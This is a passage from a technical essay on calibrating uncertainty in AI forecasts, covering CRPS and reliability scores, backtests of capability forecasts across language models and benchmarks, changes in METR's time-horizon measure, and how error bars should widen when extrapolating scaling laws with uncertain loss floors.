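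The second reading fits the hindsight example better. A flexible network that minimizes the CRPS on a small sample will tend to move each width towards 1.20|ε|, which bunches the standardized errors around ±0.589 and raises RS. Many different sets of widths give the same RS, so RS only partly guards against this, and the fit still needs a smooth σ(x) and early stopping.

The two readings predict different results on new data. If accuracy and calibration really compete, minimizing the CRPS alone should give a better CRPS but worse calibration than minimizing the combined cost. If RS prevents overfitting, the combined cost could do better on both. Camporeale and Carè's comparison on eight real datasets provides a test. In each of 50 runs per dataset, they trained a network to make the point forecasts and then fitted the widths in several ways. These included minimizing the CRPS alone, minimizing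 the combined cost, and recalibrating the combined-cost widths with a method by Kuleshov and colleagues that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. Calibration error is the largest gap between the reliability diagram and the diagonal, in percentage points, and all values are medians on test data.

| Dataset | Points | Calibration error: CRPS alone | Combined | Recalibrated | Mean CRPS: CRPS alone | Combined | Recalibrated |
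|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 24.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 26.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 768 | 29.3 | 13.0 | 29.2 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 22.6 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 15.9 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
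| Power plant | 9,568 | 12.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 13.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The combined cost gave a lower calibration error than the CRPS alone on all eight datasets. It also gave a better CRPS on six and an equal one on the other two, to the precision reported. This is evidence against a conflict between sharpness and calibration, and is what a useful regularizer would produce.

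Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, though. On the protein data, the network had roughly 1,000 weights and about 32,000 training points, so it had little room to memorize errors. Training on the CRPS alone still gave a calibration error of 13.1 points. Perhaps the optimizer found a poor solution when it had only the CRPS to minimize. Training scores would help to settle this, but the published table has only test scores.

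On two datasets, wine and protein, recalibration had a lower calibration error than the combined cost but a worse CRPS. On protein, it lowered the calibration error by 0.4 points but raised the CRPS by 27%. Camporeale and Carè take this as support for their trade-off. But on the other six datasets, recalibration made the calibration error worse and never improved the CRPS, so recalibration may have worked badly here.

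They also say that the combined cost was always better calibrated than their simplest baseline, which sorts the training data into at most ten clusters and gives each cluster one width. But in their table, the baseline was better on both measures for wine (8.0 points and a CRPS of 0.46).

The calibration error of the combined cost function was 19.5 points on the smallest dataset and fell steadily to 8.3 on the fifth smallest. Part of this error is sampling noise, since even perfectly calibrated forecasts would typically show a largest gap of about 9 points with the 92 or fewer test points that the yacht data allow. The rest suggests that a network fitted to a few dozen AI forecasts may also be poorly calibrated.

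A larger study, Dheur and Ben Taieb's *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023), compared eight calibration methods on 57 datasets and found more of a trade-off. Larger penalties on miscalibration tended to improve calibration but worsen the CRPS, the log score and the sharpness. So they chose the penalty weight that gave the best calibration on validation data without raising the CRPS by more than 10%. With that limit, every penalty they tried on networks trained with the log score improved calibration without making the CRPS worse. Recalibrating after training gave the best calibration overall, usually with a higher CRPS. A moderate weight on calibration seems to involve almost no loss of accuracy, but a heavy one does reduce it.

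### How mildly the CRPS penalizes overconfidence

There is another reason to add RS, which depends on neither a conflict nor overfitting: the CRPS's light penalty on narrow error bars.

ECMWF's memorandum gives a form of the score that makes this easy to calculate. The CRPS is the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Suppose the true errors are Gaussian with a width of 1 and the forecaster states a width s. Both averages are then mean absolute values of Gaussians, and the expected score is

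expected CRPS = √(2/π)·√(1 + s²) − s/√π

The following table compares this with the large-sample RS and with the log score for the same forecasts.

| Stated width s | Expected CRPS | Increase over s = 1 | RS | Increase in log score | Outcomes inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 21% | 0.332 | 6.11 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 8% | 0.065 | 0.81 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
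| 2 | 0.656 | 16% | 0.032 | 0.32 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.033 | 83% | 0.083 | 0.92 | 100% |

Halving the correct width makes a forecaster's 90% intervals miss 41% of outcomes, but it worsens the CRPS by only 8%. Doubling the width worsens it by 16%. A single-number forecast with no error bar scores only 41% worse than the true distribution. A forecaster who judges error bars by CRPS alone could dismiss an 8% difference as unimportant.

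The formula for Hersbach's miscalibration term explains the asymmetry. In this setting, the whole increase in the CRPS is miscalibration, so it equals √2·s·RS. The factor s shrinks as the error bar narrows, so the CRPS gives less weight to miscalibration when forecasts are overconfident. RS has no such factor, and halving the width raises it twice as much as doubling does. The two asymmetries nearly cancel in the combined cost. If each score is divided by its minimum, as the original rule for β does in effect, halving the width adds 0.259 to the sum and doubling it adds 0.274. The combined cost therefore treats overconfidence and underconfidence much more evenly than the CRPS alone. This seems to be the best argument for using ACCRUE on AI forecasts, where a single width function will rarely be right everywhere and the fit has to balance error bars that are too narrow against others that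 are too wide.

The log score, by contrast, penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. Halving the width raises the score 2.5 times as much as doubling it does, and quartering the width makes it far worse. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also concludes that the log score is good at exposing overconfident forecasts. The choice of score can therefore change which forecaster looks better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) notes that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and recommends always including the log score. One of Du's reasons, which applies directly to time horizons, is that the log score ranks forecasters the same way whether they predict hours or the logarithm of hours, while the CRPS may not.

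In an older analysis, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored two combined forecasts on 88 resolved AI questions with numerical answers. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus Prediction weights users by past performance and then makes the result more extreme, to correct for typical human biases. The two forecasts had similar mean CRPS, at 0.096 for the Community Prediction and 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction, and both were far better than the 0.172 of a uniform distribution.

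The Community Prediction also had the better log score (higher is better on Metaculus's log-score page). Metaculus called this difference clear but described the CRPS difference as rough parity. It explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst. Making those forecasts more extreme hardly changed a CRPS that was already bad, but it could make the log score much worse. For this kind of question, the correction for human bias seems to have gone in the wrong direction.

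The log score's harsher penalty does not speed up detection, because the score also varies more from one forecast to the next. If a forecaster uses half the correct width, the average disadvantage relative to the correct width reaches two standard errors after roughly 30 independent forecasts under either score. The shortfall in the number of outcomes inside the 90% intervals reaches two standard errors after about ten.

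## Collecting the errors the method learns from

ACCRUE needs past forecast errors to learn how wide to make an error bar. A weather service accumulates these errors as its forecasts come due, but someone with a scaling curve has to construct them from a small set of training runs or released models. Different ways of constructing them lead to very different error bars.

### Four kinds of error from the same runs

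The residuals of the fitted curve are the quickest errors to collect, but the fit has already made them small because they come from the points that determined the curve. Hu and colleagues also call the errors that ACCRUE learns from "residuals", but they mean the gap between a model's output and the truth.

Leave-one-out errors avoid this. The forecaster removes one run, refits the curve to the others and predicts the missing run. The forecaster can also hold out only the largest runs and forecast them from the smaller ones. An expanding-window backtest does this at several cutoffs. The forecaster fits the curve to everything before the first cutoff, forecasts what came after, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats.

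The made-up model family from earlier shows how much the choice matters. Its five noise-free pilots span two orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecaster again fits the wrong shape, a power law with no floor. The backtest uses cutoffs after the second, third and fourth pilots.

| Errors | Orders of magnitude beyond the fitted runs | Number of errors | Root-mean-square error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
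| Residuals | 0 | 5 | 0.018 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 for three runs, 0.5 for two | 5 | 0.037 |
| Backtest | 0.5 | 3 | 0.034 |
| Backtest | 1 | 2 | 0.068 |
| Backtest | 1.5 | 1 | 0.109 |
| The real forecast | 2 | 1 | 0.224 |

Holding out only the largest run gives one of the three errors at half an order of magnitude, 0.045 nats. If the forecaster took the error bar's width from the residuals, the real forecast would miss by almost 13 standard deviations. It would miss by six if the width came from the leave-one-out errors, and by two if it came from the single error at 1.5 orders of magnitude. The six backtest errors are also all positive, which is a sign that the curve is biased.

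Only errors made at the intended extrapolation distance show how far off the forecast is likely to be, because a curve of the wrong shape can fit the data well and still be wrong outside their range. Even when the shape is right, the fit's residuals are smaller than the forecast error. In the earlier example with the correct curve, a known floor and 1% noise, the residuals would typically be 0.8% of the excess loss, while the forecast error at a hundred times C₀ would be 2.2%.

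Collecting errors at the right extrapolation distance leaves fewer of them to learn from. Each of the five pilots gives a residual, but none gives an error for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude, because the forecaster would have to fit a line to one point. Nine pilots spread over four orders of magnitude would give three such errors, if each fit used at least three runs. Extending the range upwards would take much more compute, since the largest of the five pilots already uses 69% of their combined total. Adding smaller pilots instead would take little compute, but very small models may not follow the same curve.

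Published scaling studies rarely have many spare data points for collecting errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Many did not report how many data points they used for each fit. Those that did used between four and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than two billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law can cover.

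Backtest errors are also flawed, because early cutoffs leave few runs to fit. With the correct curve and 1% noise, a forecast one order of magnitude ahead has a typical error of 2.4% from three pilots and 1.7% from all five. Noise alone would therefore make error bars learned from the early cutoffs somewhat too wide for the final forecast. That seems a much smaller problem than error bars that don't account for the curve's shape.

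For capability trends, leave-one-out errors are also computed with hindsight, because the fit includes models released after the one it predicts. In March 2026, METR used a version of the technique to compare ways of estimating time horizons, leaving out a whole family of similar tasks at a time so that results on related tasks could not inform the prediction. This tests how well a curve predicts an existing model's success on unfamiliar tasks, but not how well a trend predicts the next model.

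### A backtest on 38 language models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran an expanding-window backtest of capability forecasts. They took 38 models from a public leaderboard, with scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MUSR (reasoning), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). Each model also had an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

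The comparison covers six forecasting routes, each starting from either release date or training compute. Two fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first use a straight line to forecast general capability, measured by either Elo rating or PC-1, then convert that forecast to a benchmark score with an S-curve. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models.

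Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first group to forecast the second, then to the first two to forecast the third, and then to the first three to forecast the fourth. They measured the error only on frontier models. A model was on the frontier if no earlier model had a higher score or, for the routes that start from compute, if no model with less compute did. The root-mean-square errors, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, were as follows.

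| Starting from | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

This spread would have been hard to predict from how well the straight lines fit. All four lines from an input to a capability measure had an R² of at least 0.91, meaning they accounted for at least 91% of the variation among the frontier models, but the errors of the routes built on them ranged from 0.082 to 0.197.

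Pimpale and colleagues made their own forecasts with the route from release date through Elo, which had an error of 0.095. The PC-1 route had a slightly lower error, but it needs benchmark scores that frontier models often lack, whereas nearly all of these models have Elo ratings. If 0.095 were the right standard deviation for a Gaussian, a 90% interval would extend about 16 percentage points on either side of the forecast.

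There are good reasons to doubt that this width is right. Some of the test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. Their forecasts ran about a year or more ahead. One gave a 95% interval almost two years wide for when agents would reach 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The backtest also used tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, while the forecasts were for agents doing software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

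There were also few frontier models to test on. In Pimpale and colleagues' published scores, only four models after the first group reached the frontier on MMLU-Pro by release date: Qwen1.5-32B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. At most one did on MUSR, because no later model beat a DeepSeek model from January 2024. The total over all six benchmarks is between about 15 and 25, depending on how ties in the rounded scores are resolved.

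Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor scored 38%, which looks more like a failure of the automatic marking than a loss of ability. The frontier rule keeps that score out of the test errors, but a forecaster who collected errors for all models would have to decide whether to keep it. If they did, ACCRUE would treat it as an ordinary miss and widen the error bars.

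### What a short record can show

The average RS of about 0.40/N that correct widths produce has a short derivation. For any value η, each of the N standardized errors lies at or below η with probability Φ(η). If the errors are independent, the observed share C(η) has variance Φ(η)·(1 − Φ(η))/N. Integrating this variance over all η gives

expected RS = 1/(N·√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/N

If every width is s times the correct one, the expected RS is the large-sample value from the previous section plus 0.399/(s·N).

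| Independent errors | Expected RS: correct widths | Widths doubled | Widths halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.145 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.073 |

With four to six errors, a forecaster whose error bars are twice as wide as they should be can expect a better RS than one whose error bars are right. Doubling the widths squeezes the standardized errors toward zero, which reduces the random scatter in the staircase. This lowers the RS by more than the miscalibration raises it. Even with ten errors, a single RS of 0.05 barely indicates whether the widths are correct or doubled.

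Counting outcomes inside intervals is no more decisive. With ten independent 90% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of two or more misses. A forecaster whose intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes has a 38% chance of one miss or none, which would look fine. Telling these two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence takes about 70 independent forecasts. (That allows a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the calibrated forecaster and a 20% chance of missing the overconfident one.)

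In weather forecasting, this kind of noise hardly matters. Bandy and colleagues had thousands of hourly temperature errors. If these were independent, chance would add only 0.00005 to the RS of the fitting data, and the measured coverage of a 90% interval on the test data would have a standard error of half a percentage point. Neighbouring hours have similar weather, so the errors are not independent. But even with only a tenth as many independent errors, the standard error would be just 1.4 percentage points.

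### Errors that share a model, a developer or a cutoff

The 15 to 25 frontier errors in the backtest provide less information than the same number of independent errors would. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that a single component explains around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, so a new model that is much better than its release date would suggest will tend to beat the forecast on several benchmarks at once.

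The loss can be put roughly into numbers. If m errors are jointly Gaussian with the same width and every pair has correlation ρ, then for estimating the width they are worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ²)

independent errors. The correlation enters as a square because the width depends on squared errors. With ρ = 0.5, six benchmark errors for one model are worth 2.7 independent errors. With ρ = 0.8 they are worth 1.4.

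Forecasts can also miss in the same way for models from the same developer. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba's Qwen team built 27 of the 38 models in the backtest. When Ho and colleagues fitted one capability number per model, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimize for different things. If they are right, ten errors from Claude models on a coding benchmark mostly reflect the same fact, that Claude is better at coding than its capability number predicts.

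The sharing that worries me least in weather and most here would be the cutoff.

Every forecast from one cutoff relies on the same fitted curve, so an error in its slope affects all of them. If progress speeds up after the cutoff, they will all be too low. The backtest of the 38 models had only three cutoffs, so it had only three fitted trends per route and benchmark.

Suppose 20 errors have a root-mean-square of 0.095. If they are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true width runs from 0.073 to 0.137. If they carry only as much information as four independent errors, the interval runs from 0.057 to 0.27, which is wide enough to include the error of every route in the table.

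A forecaster can at least give related errors less weight. When METR fits time horizons, it gives each task in a family of k tasks a weight of 1/√k, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The same weights would work in ACCRUE, applied to the average CRPS and to the steps of the RS staircase. To test the fitted widths, the forecaster should hold out whole models or whole cutoffs, since an error from the same model on another benchmark would leak information about the held-out error.

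### When the measure changes

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether public data can support forecasts of this kind. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems that Costa selected, so its percentages describe only those systems.

Training compute was available for 43 of the systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. If a forecaster who wanted to learn how errors in time horizon grow with compute used three of those seven for the first fit, four would remain to supply errors. Newer releases are unlikely to help much, because compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

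None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon in Costa's data, probably in part because the data include only the newer version of METR's measure. METR's update log lists earlier measurements of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and other open-weight models.

The sample also depends heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally represented sources. METR's measurements share tasks and fitting choices, so one mistake can affect many of them. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

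Changing the task suite has a larger effect. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its original suite and the enlarged one from January 2026, and fitted a straight line between the two sets of horizons on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b·log₂(old horizon)

The slope b was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and past errors measured in doublings would stay the same, because the constant a cancels when the forecaster converts both the forecast and the outcome. With a slope of 1.206, every past error grows by 20.6%, so widths learned from the old errors would be about 17% too narrow on the new scale.

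However, the slope may depend on very few models. METR's January announcement gives old and new horizons for seven models, and the same regression on those seven has a slope of 1.26. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope falls to 1.03. Both versions had horizons between 3 and 9 minutes, within the range where Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. In that range, a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot, which may be why the horizons of these two models fell so much. For models with horizons of an hour or more, the new suite might do little more than multiply the old horizons by a constant, though five models are weak evidence for that.

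Mixing the two versions is worse than leaving old errors unconverted. A perfect forecast of GPT-5's original horizon would show an error of +0.63 doublings when checked against the new figure. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the error would be −1.24 doublings. ACCRUE would learn from both errors as if the forecasting method had caused them.

The new suite also reduced the noise in the outcomes. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. If the uncertainty is roughly Gaussian on a logarithmic scale in both cases, its standard deviation fell from 0.90 to 0.54 doublings. Forecast errors from the old suite therefore contain more measurement noise than a forecaster should expect now, and error bars learned from them would be too wide.

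The cleanest fix is to rerun the whole backtest on the new measurements, but this shortens the record. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Converting the old errors keeps more of them but adds the uncertainty in the slope, so an old error of one doubling could correspond to between 1.02 and 1.39 doublings.

Forecasters now face this choice again. In November 2026, METR published another capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take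 about 31 systems measured on both versions, if they were as noisy and as widely spread as the original seven.

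## Making the width grow with extrapolation distance

Forecasters can only collect errors at compute scales that have already been reached, but they need forecasts for larger ones, so ACCRUE has to extrapolate the error bar's width as well as the loss. How well it does this depends on which input it uses to predict the width.

Suppose a developer has nine pilot runs, in half-decade steps from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations) of training compute, and wants to forecast the loss at 10^25. Suppose also, for now, that the developer knows the loss floor exactly. Each run has independent noise with a standard deviation s of 1% of its excess loss, so the logarithm of excess loss is a straight line in log compute plus noise of constant size.

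### Widths learned as a function of compute

Compute is the obvious input for the width. A simple stand-in for the ACCRUE fit is to multiply the size of each error by 1.25, so that it equals σ on average, and regress the results on log compute. If the true width is the same at every scale, the fitted width at 10^22 has a standard error of about half the true width for a straight line and 0.7 times the true width for a cubic. At 10^25, the standard error equals the true width for a straight line, and is 4 times the true width for a quadratic and 18 times for a cubic. Even the straight line gives a zero or negative width at that scale about one time in six. Camporeale's scheme allows polynomials up to the tenth order.

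Neural networks fail less obviously. If their neurons saturate, each neuron's output levels off outside the range of the data, and σ stays near its value at the edge. With rectified linear neurons, which don't saturate at the top, log σ continues as a straight line, so σ grows or shrinks exponentially. With nine errors, a slope of one standard error, arising by chance, would multiply or divide the width at 10^25 by about 2.5. In both cases, the width there depends much more on the architecture than on the errors.

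More pilots at the same sizes would steady these fits without making them right. A width learned from residuals is not only too small, as the earlier example showed, but also changes in the wrong direction. For a least-squares line through the nine pilots, the variance of the residual at a distance of d orders of magnitude from their centre at 10^20 is

s²(1 − 1/9 − d²/15)

The fitted line tilts towards the outermost points, so the residuals are smallest at the ends. Their standard deviation falls from 0.94s at the centre to 0.79s at 10^22 FLOP. A quadratic that matched these variances exactly would reach zero at about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP and be negative at 10^25 FLOP.

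### The width of a straight-line forecast

For a new run, the signs are reversed. At 10^25, five orders of magnitude from the centre, the variance of the forecast error is

s²(1 + 1/9 + 25/15) = 2.78s²

The 1 is the new run's noise, the 1/9 is the error in the line's height, and the 25/15 is the error in its slope, where 15 is the sum of the pilots' squared distances from their centre. The width is therefore 1.67s. If the developer builds a 90% interval from s alone, it will contain only 68% of outcomes.

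To express the widths in nats, take as the truth a curve that Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted to language models with 47 million to 983 million parameters:

L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084)

This gives a loss of 1.514 nats at 10^25.

| Compute of new run | Orders of magnitude beyond the pilots | Width (% of excess loss) | Width (nats) | Outcomes inside a 90% interval built from s |
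|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.0101 | 84% |
| 10^23 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.0093 | 79% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.0087 | 73% |
| 10^25 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.0081 | 68% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 1.87 | 0.0075 | 62% |

The error bar's width grows as a percentage of excess loss but shrinks in nats, because the excess loss falls faster than the percentage rises. A forecaster who wants the width to grow with extrapolation distance should therefore fit ACCRUE to errors in the logarithm of excess loss, then convert to nats.

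The 68% coverage is also optimistic, because it assumes that the developer knows s. Estimating s from the nine residuals by the usual formula lowers the coverage to 64%. Using the root-mean-square of the residuals instead, which doesn't correct for the two fitted parameters, lowers it to 59%. A correct interval has a half-width of 3.2 times the estimated s, about double the 1.6 that a forecaster would get from residual spread alone.

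A band that covers only uncertainty in the fit, like the bootstrap intervals discussed earlier, is also too narrow. In the nine-run example, a 90% band of this kind would contain 81% of outcomes at 10^25. Zhao and Ren plot such a band for a set of synthetic pilots and note that it also depends on the floor and the power law being right.

### One slope error in every forecast

ACCRUE assumes that errors are independent draws. But forecasts for 10^25 and 10^26 use the same fitted line, and their errors have a correlation of

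(1/9 + 5·6/15) / √(2.78 × 3.51) = 0.68

All of this correlation comes from the line. Without the new runs' own noise, it would exceed 0.999.

If both 90% intervals have the right width and one misses, the other has a 37% chance of missing too, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, the two outcomes provide as much information for estimating a width as about 1.4 independent errors.

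The correlation is useful once the first result arrives. If the run at 10^25 has an excess loss 2% above the forecast, the developer should raise the forecast for 10^26 by about 1.5%. The width at 10^26 then falls from 1.87s to 1.38s. Refitting the line to ten runs makes both changes automatically. A width function learned by ACCRUE can make neither, so the developer has to refit the curve and compute the new width.

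### Extrapolation distance as the input

In the example, the width depends on the extrapolation distance h through the term (h + 2)²/15, where 2 is half the range of the pilots. This suggests a general form for ACCRUE to learn:

σ(h)² = a + b·(h + R/2)²

R is the range of the pilots in orders of magnitude, and a and b are positive. The width can't become negative or shrink with distance, and it has only two parameters to fit to a short record.

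Learning them requires errors from real extrapolations, so the forecaster needs a backtest. If each fit uses at least three runs, the nine pilots give six errors at half an order of magnitude and one fewer at each further half-step, which leaves a single error at three orders. An early cutoff can greatly inflate the error bar. The single error at three orders comes from a line through the three smallest pilots, and its true width is 5.1s, three times the width the final forecast needs.

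The forecaster can correct for this by dividing each backtest error by the factor that theory gives for its own fit:

q = √(1 + 1/k + d²/S)

Here k is the number of runs in the fit, d is the distance from their centre to the forecast, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that centre. If the line is straight and the noise is constant, the scaled errors have the same width s at every distance. If their spread grows with h, the curve is bending or the noise is changing, and ACCRUE can learn the extra growth. The forecaster then multiplies the learned width by the final forecast's q, which is 1.67. Nobody seems to have tested this scaling on real training runs. With only 21 errors that share nine pilots, a forecaster could detect only a large departure from constant width.

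The errors must also come from the right kind of extrapolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* makes this a condition for calibrating prediction intervals: the held-out runs must lie along the axis being extrapolated. Results from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show why. They trained a grid of 134 language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted two formulas to part of it. One was the Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for model size and data to a floor:

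L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. The paper's Skaling law raises the sum of the two terms to a further power k, so the benefit of more data depends on model size. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of total loss.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla law | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range of the fit | 0.81 | 0.33 |
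| Larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Both, at about 10^22 FLOP | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The last row contains only three runs, at roughly ten times the compute of the largest model in the grid. From the first row to the last, the error grew 6.4-fold for the Chinchilla law and 2.1-fold for the Skaling law. On a larger public grid called Farseer, it grew 3.2-fold for the Chinchilla law and 5.6-fold for the Skaling law. A forecaster therefore can't reuse a growth rate from other runs, or even from a different formula fitted to the same runs. A good fit inside the range doesn't rule out fast error growth either, since the Chinchilla law accounted for 99.2% of the variation there.

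Small errors in slope can cause large errors in a decision. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) extrapolated the losses of two training recipes to find where one would overtake the other. One recipe's losses deviated from the predicted curve before compute reached ten times that of the fitted runs, and the other's did so before thirty times. The extrapolation put the crossover between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops (10^18 FLOP), but it happened between 200 and 300.

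### A slightly wrong floor

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the floor. In practice, the developer has to get it from theory, an earlier model family or the fit itself. Suppose the true curve is still the one above, with a floor of 1.030 nats, but the developer assumes a slightly different floor. The developer subtracts that floor from each loss and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The next table leaves out the noise, so every error in it comes from the wrong floor.

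| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest misfit among pilots (% of excess loss) | Forecast at 10^25 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.078 | 0.3 | 1.492 | +0.022 |
| 0.98 | 0.081 | 0.2 | 1.502 | +0.011 |
| 1.03 | 0.084 | 0 | 1.514 | 0 |
| 1.08 | 0.088 | 0.2 | 1.526 | −0.012 |
| 1.13 | 0.091 | 0.4 | 1.538 | −0.025 |

With 1% noise, nobody would notice misfits of 0.2% to 0.4%. But a floor 0.10 nats too low causes a forecast error of 0.022 nats, about two and a half times the width the developer would state. Even with the slope error included, the 90% interval would contain the outcome only about one time in five.

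The uncertainty of the fitted parameters doesn't include the error from using the wrong floor. With a floor of 0.93, the fitted exponent is 0.078 with a standard error of about 0.001, while the true exponent is 0.084. Resampling the pilots would give the same small standard error, because every refit would subtract the same wrong floor.

A backtest would also have difficulty detecting the effect of the floor. The floor would make lines fitted to the first five pilots miss the run at 10^22 by about 1.1%, but the random error of such a forecast is about 2%, and the nine pilots allow only three tests at that distance.

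Estimating the floor as part of the fit gives a more honest error bar than fixing it in advance. By a linear approximation, the floor estimated from the nine pilots has a standard error of 0.15 nats. Ajroldi and colleagues' real fits have standard errors of similar size. Including the floor's uncertainty raises the width at 10^25 from 0.008 to 0.037 nats, so a developer who fixes the floor leaves out most of the uncertainty.

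Those fits also show that freeing the floor still leaves out uncertainty about which law to use. With the Chinchilla law, Ajroldi and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.418 nats with a standard error of 0.25. With the Skaling law and the same runs, they estimated 1.03 nats with a standard error of 0.087. On held-out models with 1.7 billion parameters, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 nats for the Chinchilla law and 0.0056 for the Skaling law. The law with the smaller standard error also forecast better here, but that isn't guaranteed.

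The grid of 134 models shows more clearly that the floor can be much more uncertain than its spread across refits suggests. Videau and colleagues refitted each law to five different subsets of the runs. The Chinchilla floor was 1.75 nats with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the refits, and the Skaling floor was 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The two floors differ by 0.61 nats, about ten times the larger standard deviation. When they fitted the Chinchilla law only to the lower-compute edges of the grid, its floor moved to 2.16, again with a standard deviation of 0.02.

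They explain that the floor and the power k trade off against each other. A loss that flattens because it is near a high floor looks much like one that is falling slowly towards a low floor, and none of their runs was large enough to separate the two. The Skaling floor was only 0.03 nats on the Farseer grid, and Videau and colleagues say this shouldn't be taken as evidence that language has no irreducible loss.

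Other studies have found the same sensitivity. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from the Pythia family with and without a floor, and the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. It warns that fitting a line to excess loss requires an extremely accurate floor, which usually isn't available until the full curve has been fitted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes gave curves that agreed near the data but had widely varying floors. The choice of floor even changed which of two placements of a transformer's normalization layers was predicted to do better at scales beyond the tests. The older placement eventually came out ahead when each had its own floor, but the newer one stayed ahead when they shared one.

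When two models do share a floor, comparing them can be safer than forecasting a single loss, because an error in the floor largely cancels in the comparison but not in the forecast. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two ways of building a model that handles images and text. Lowering the assumed floor reduced every fitted exponent, but the gap between the two designs' exponents on multimodal data stayed between 0.077 and 0.078 for any floor within 10% of the best fit.

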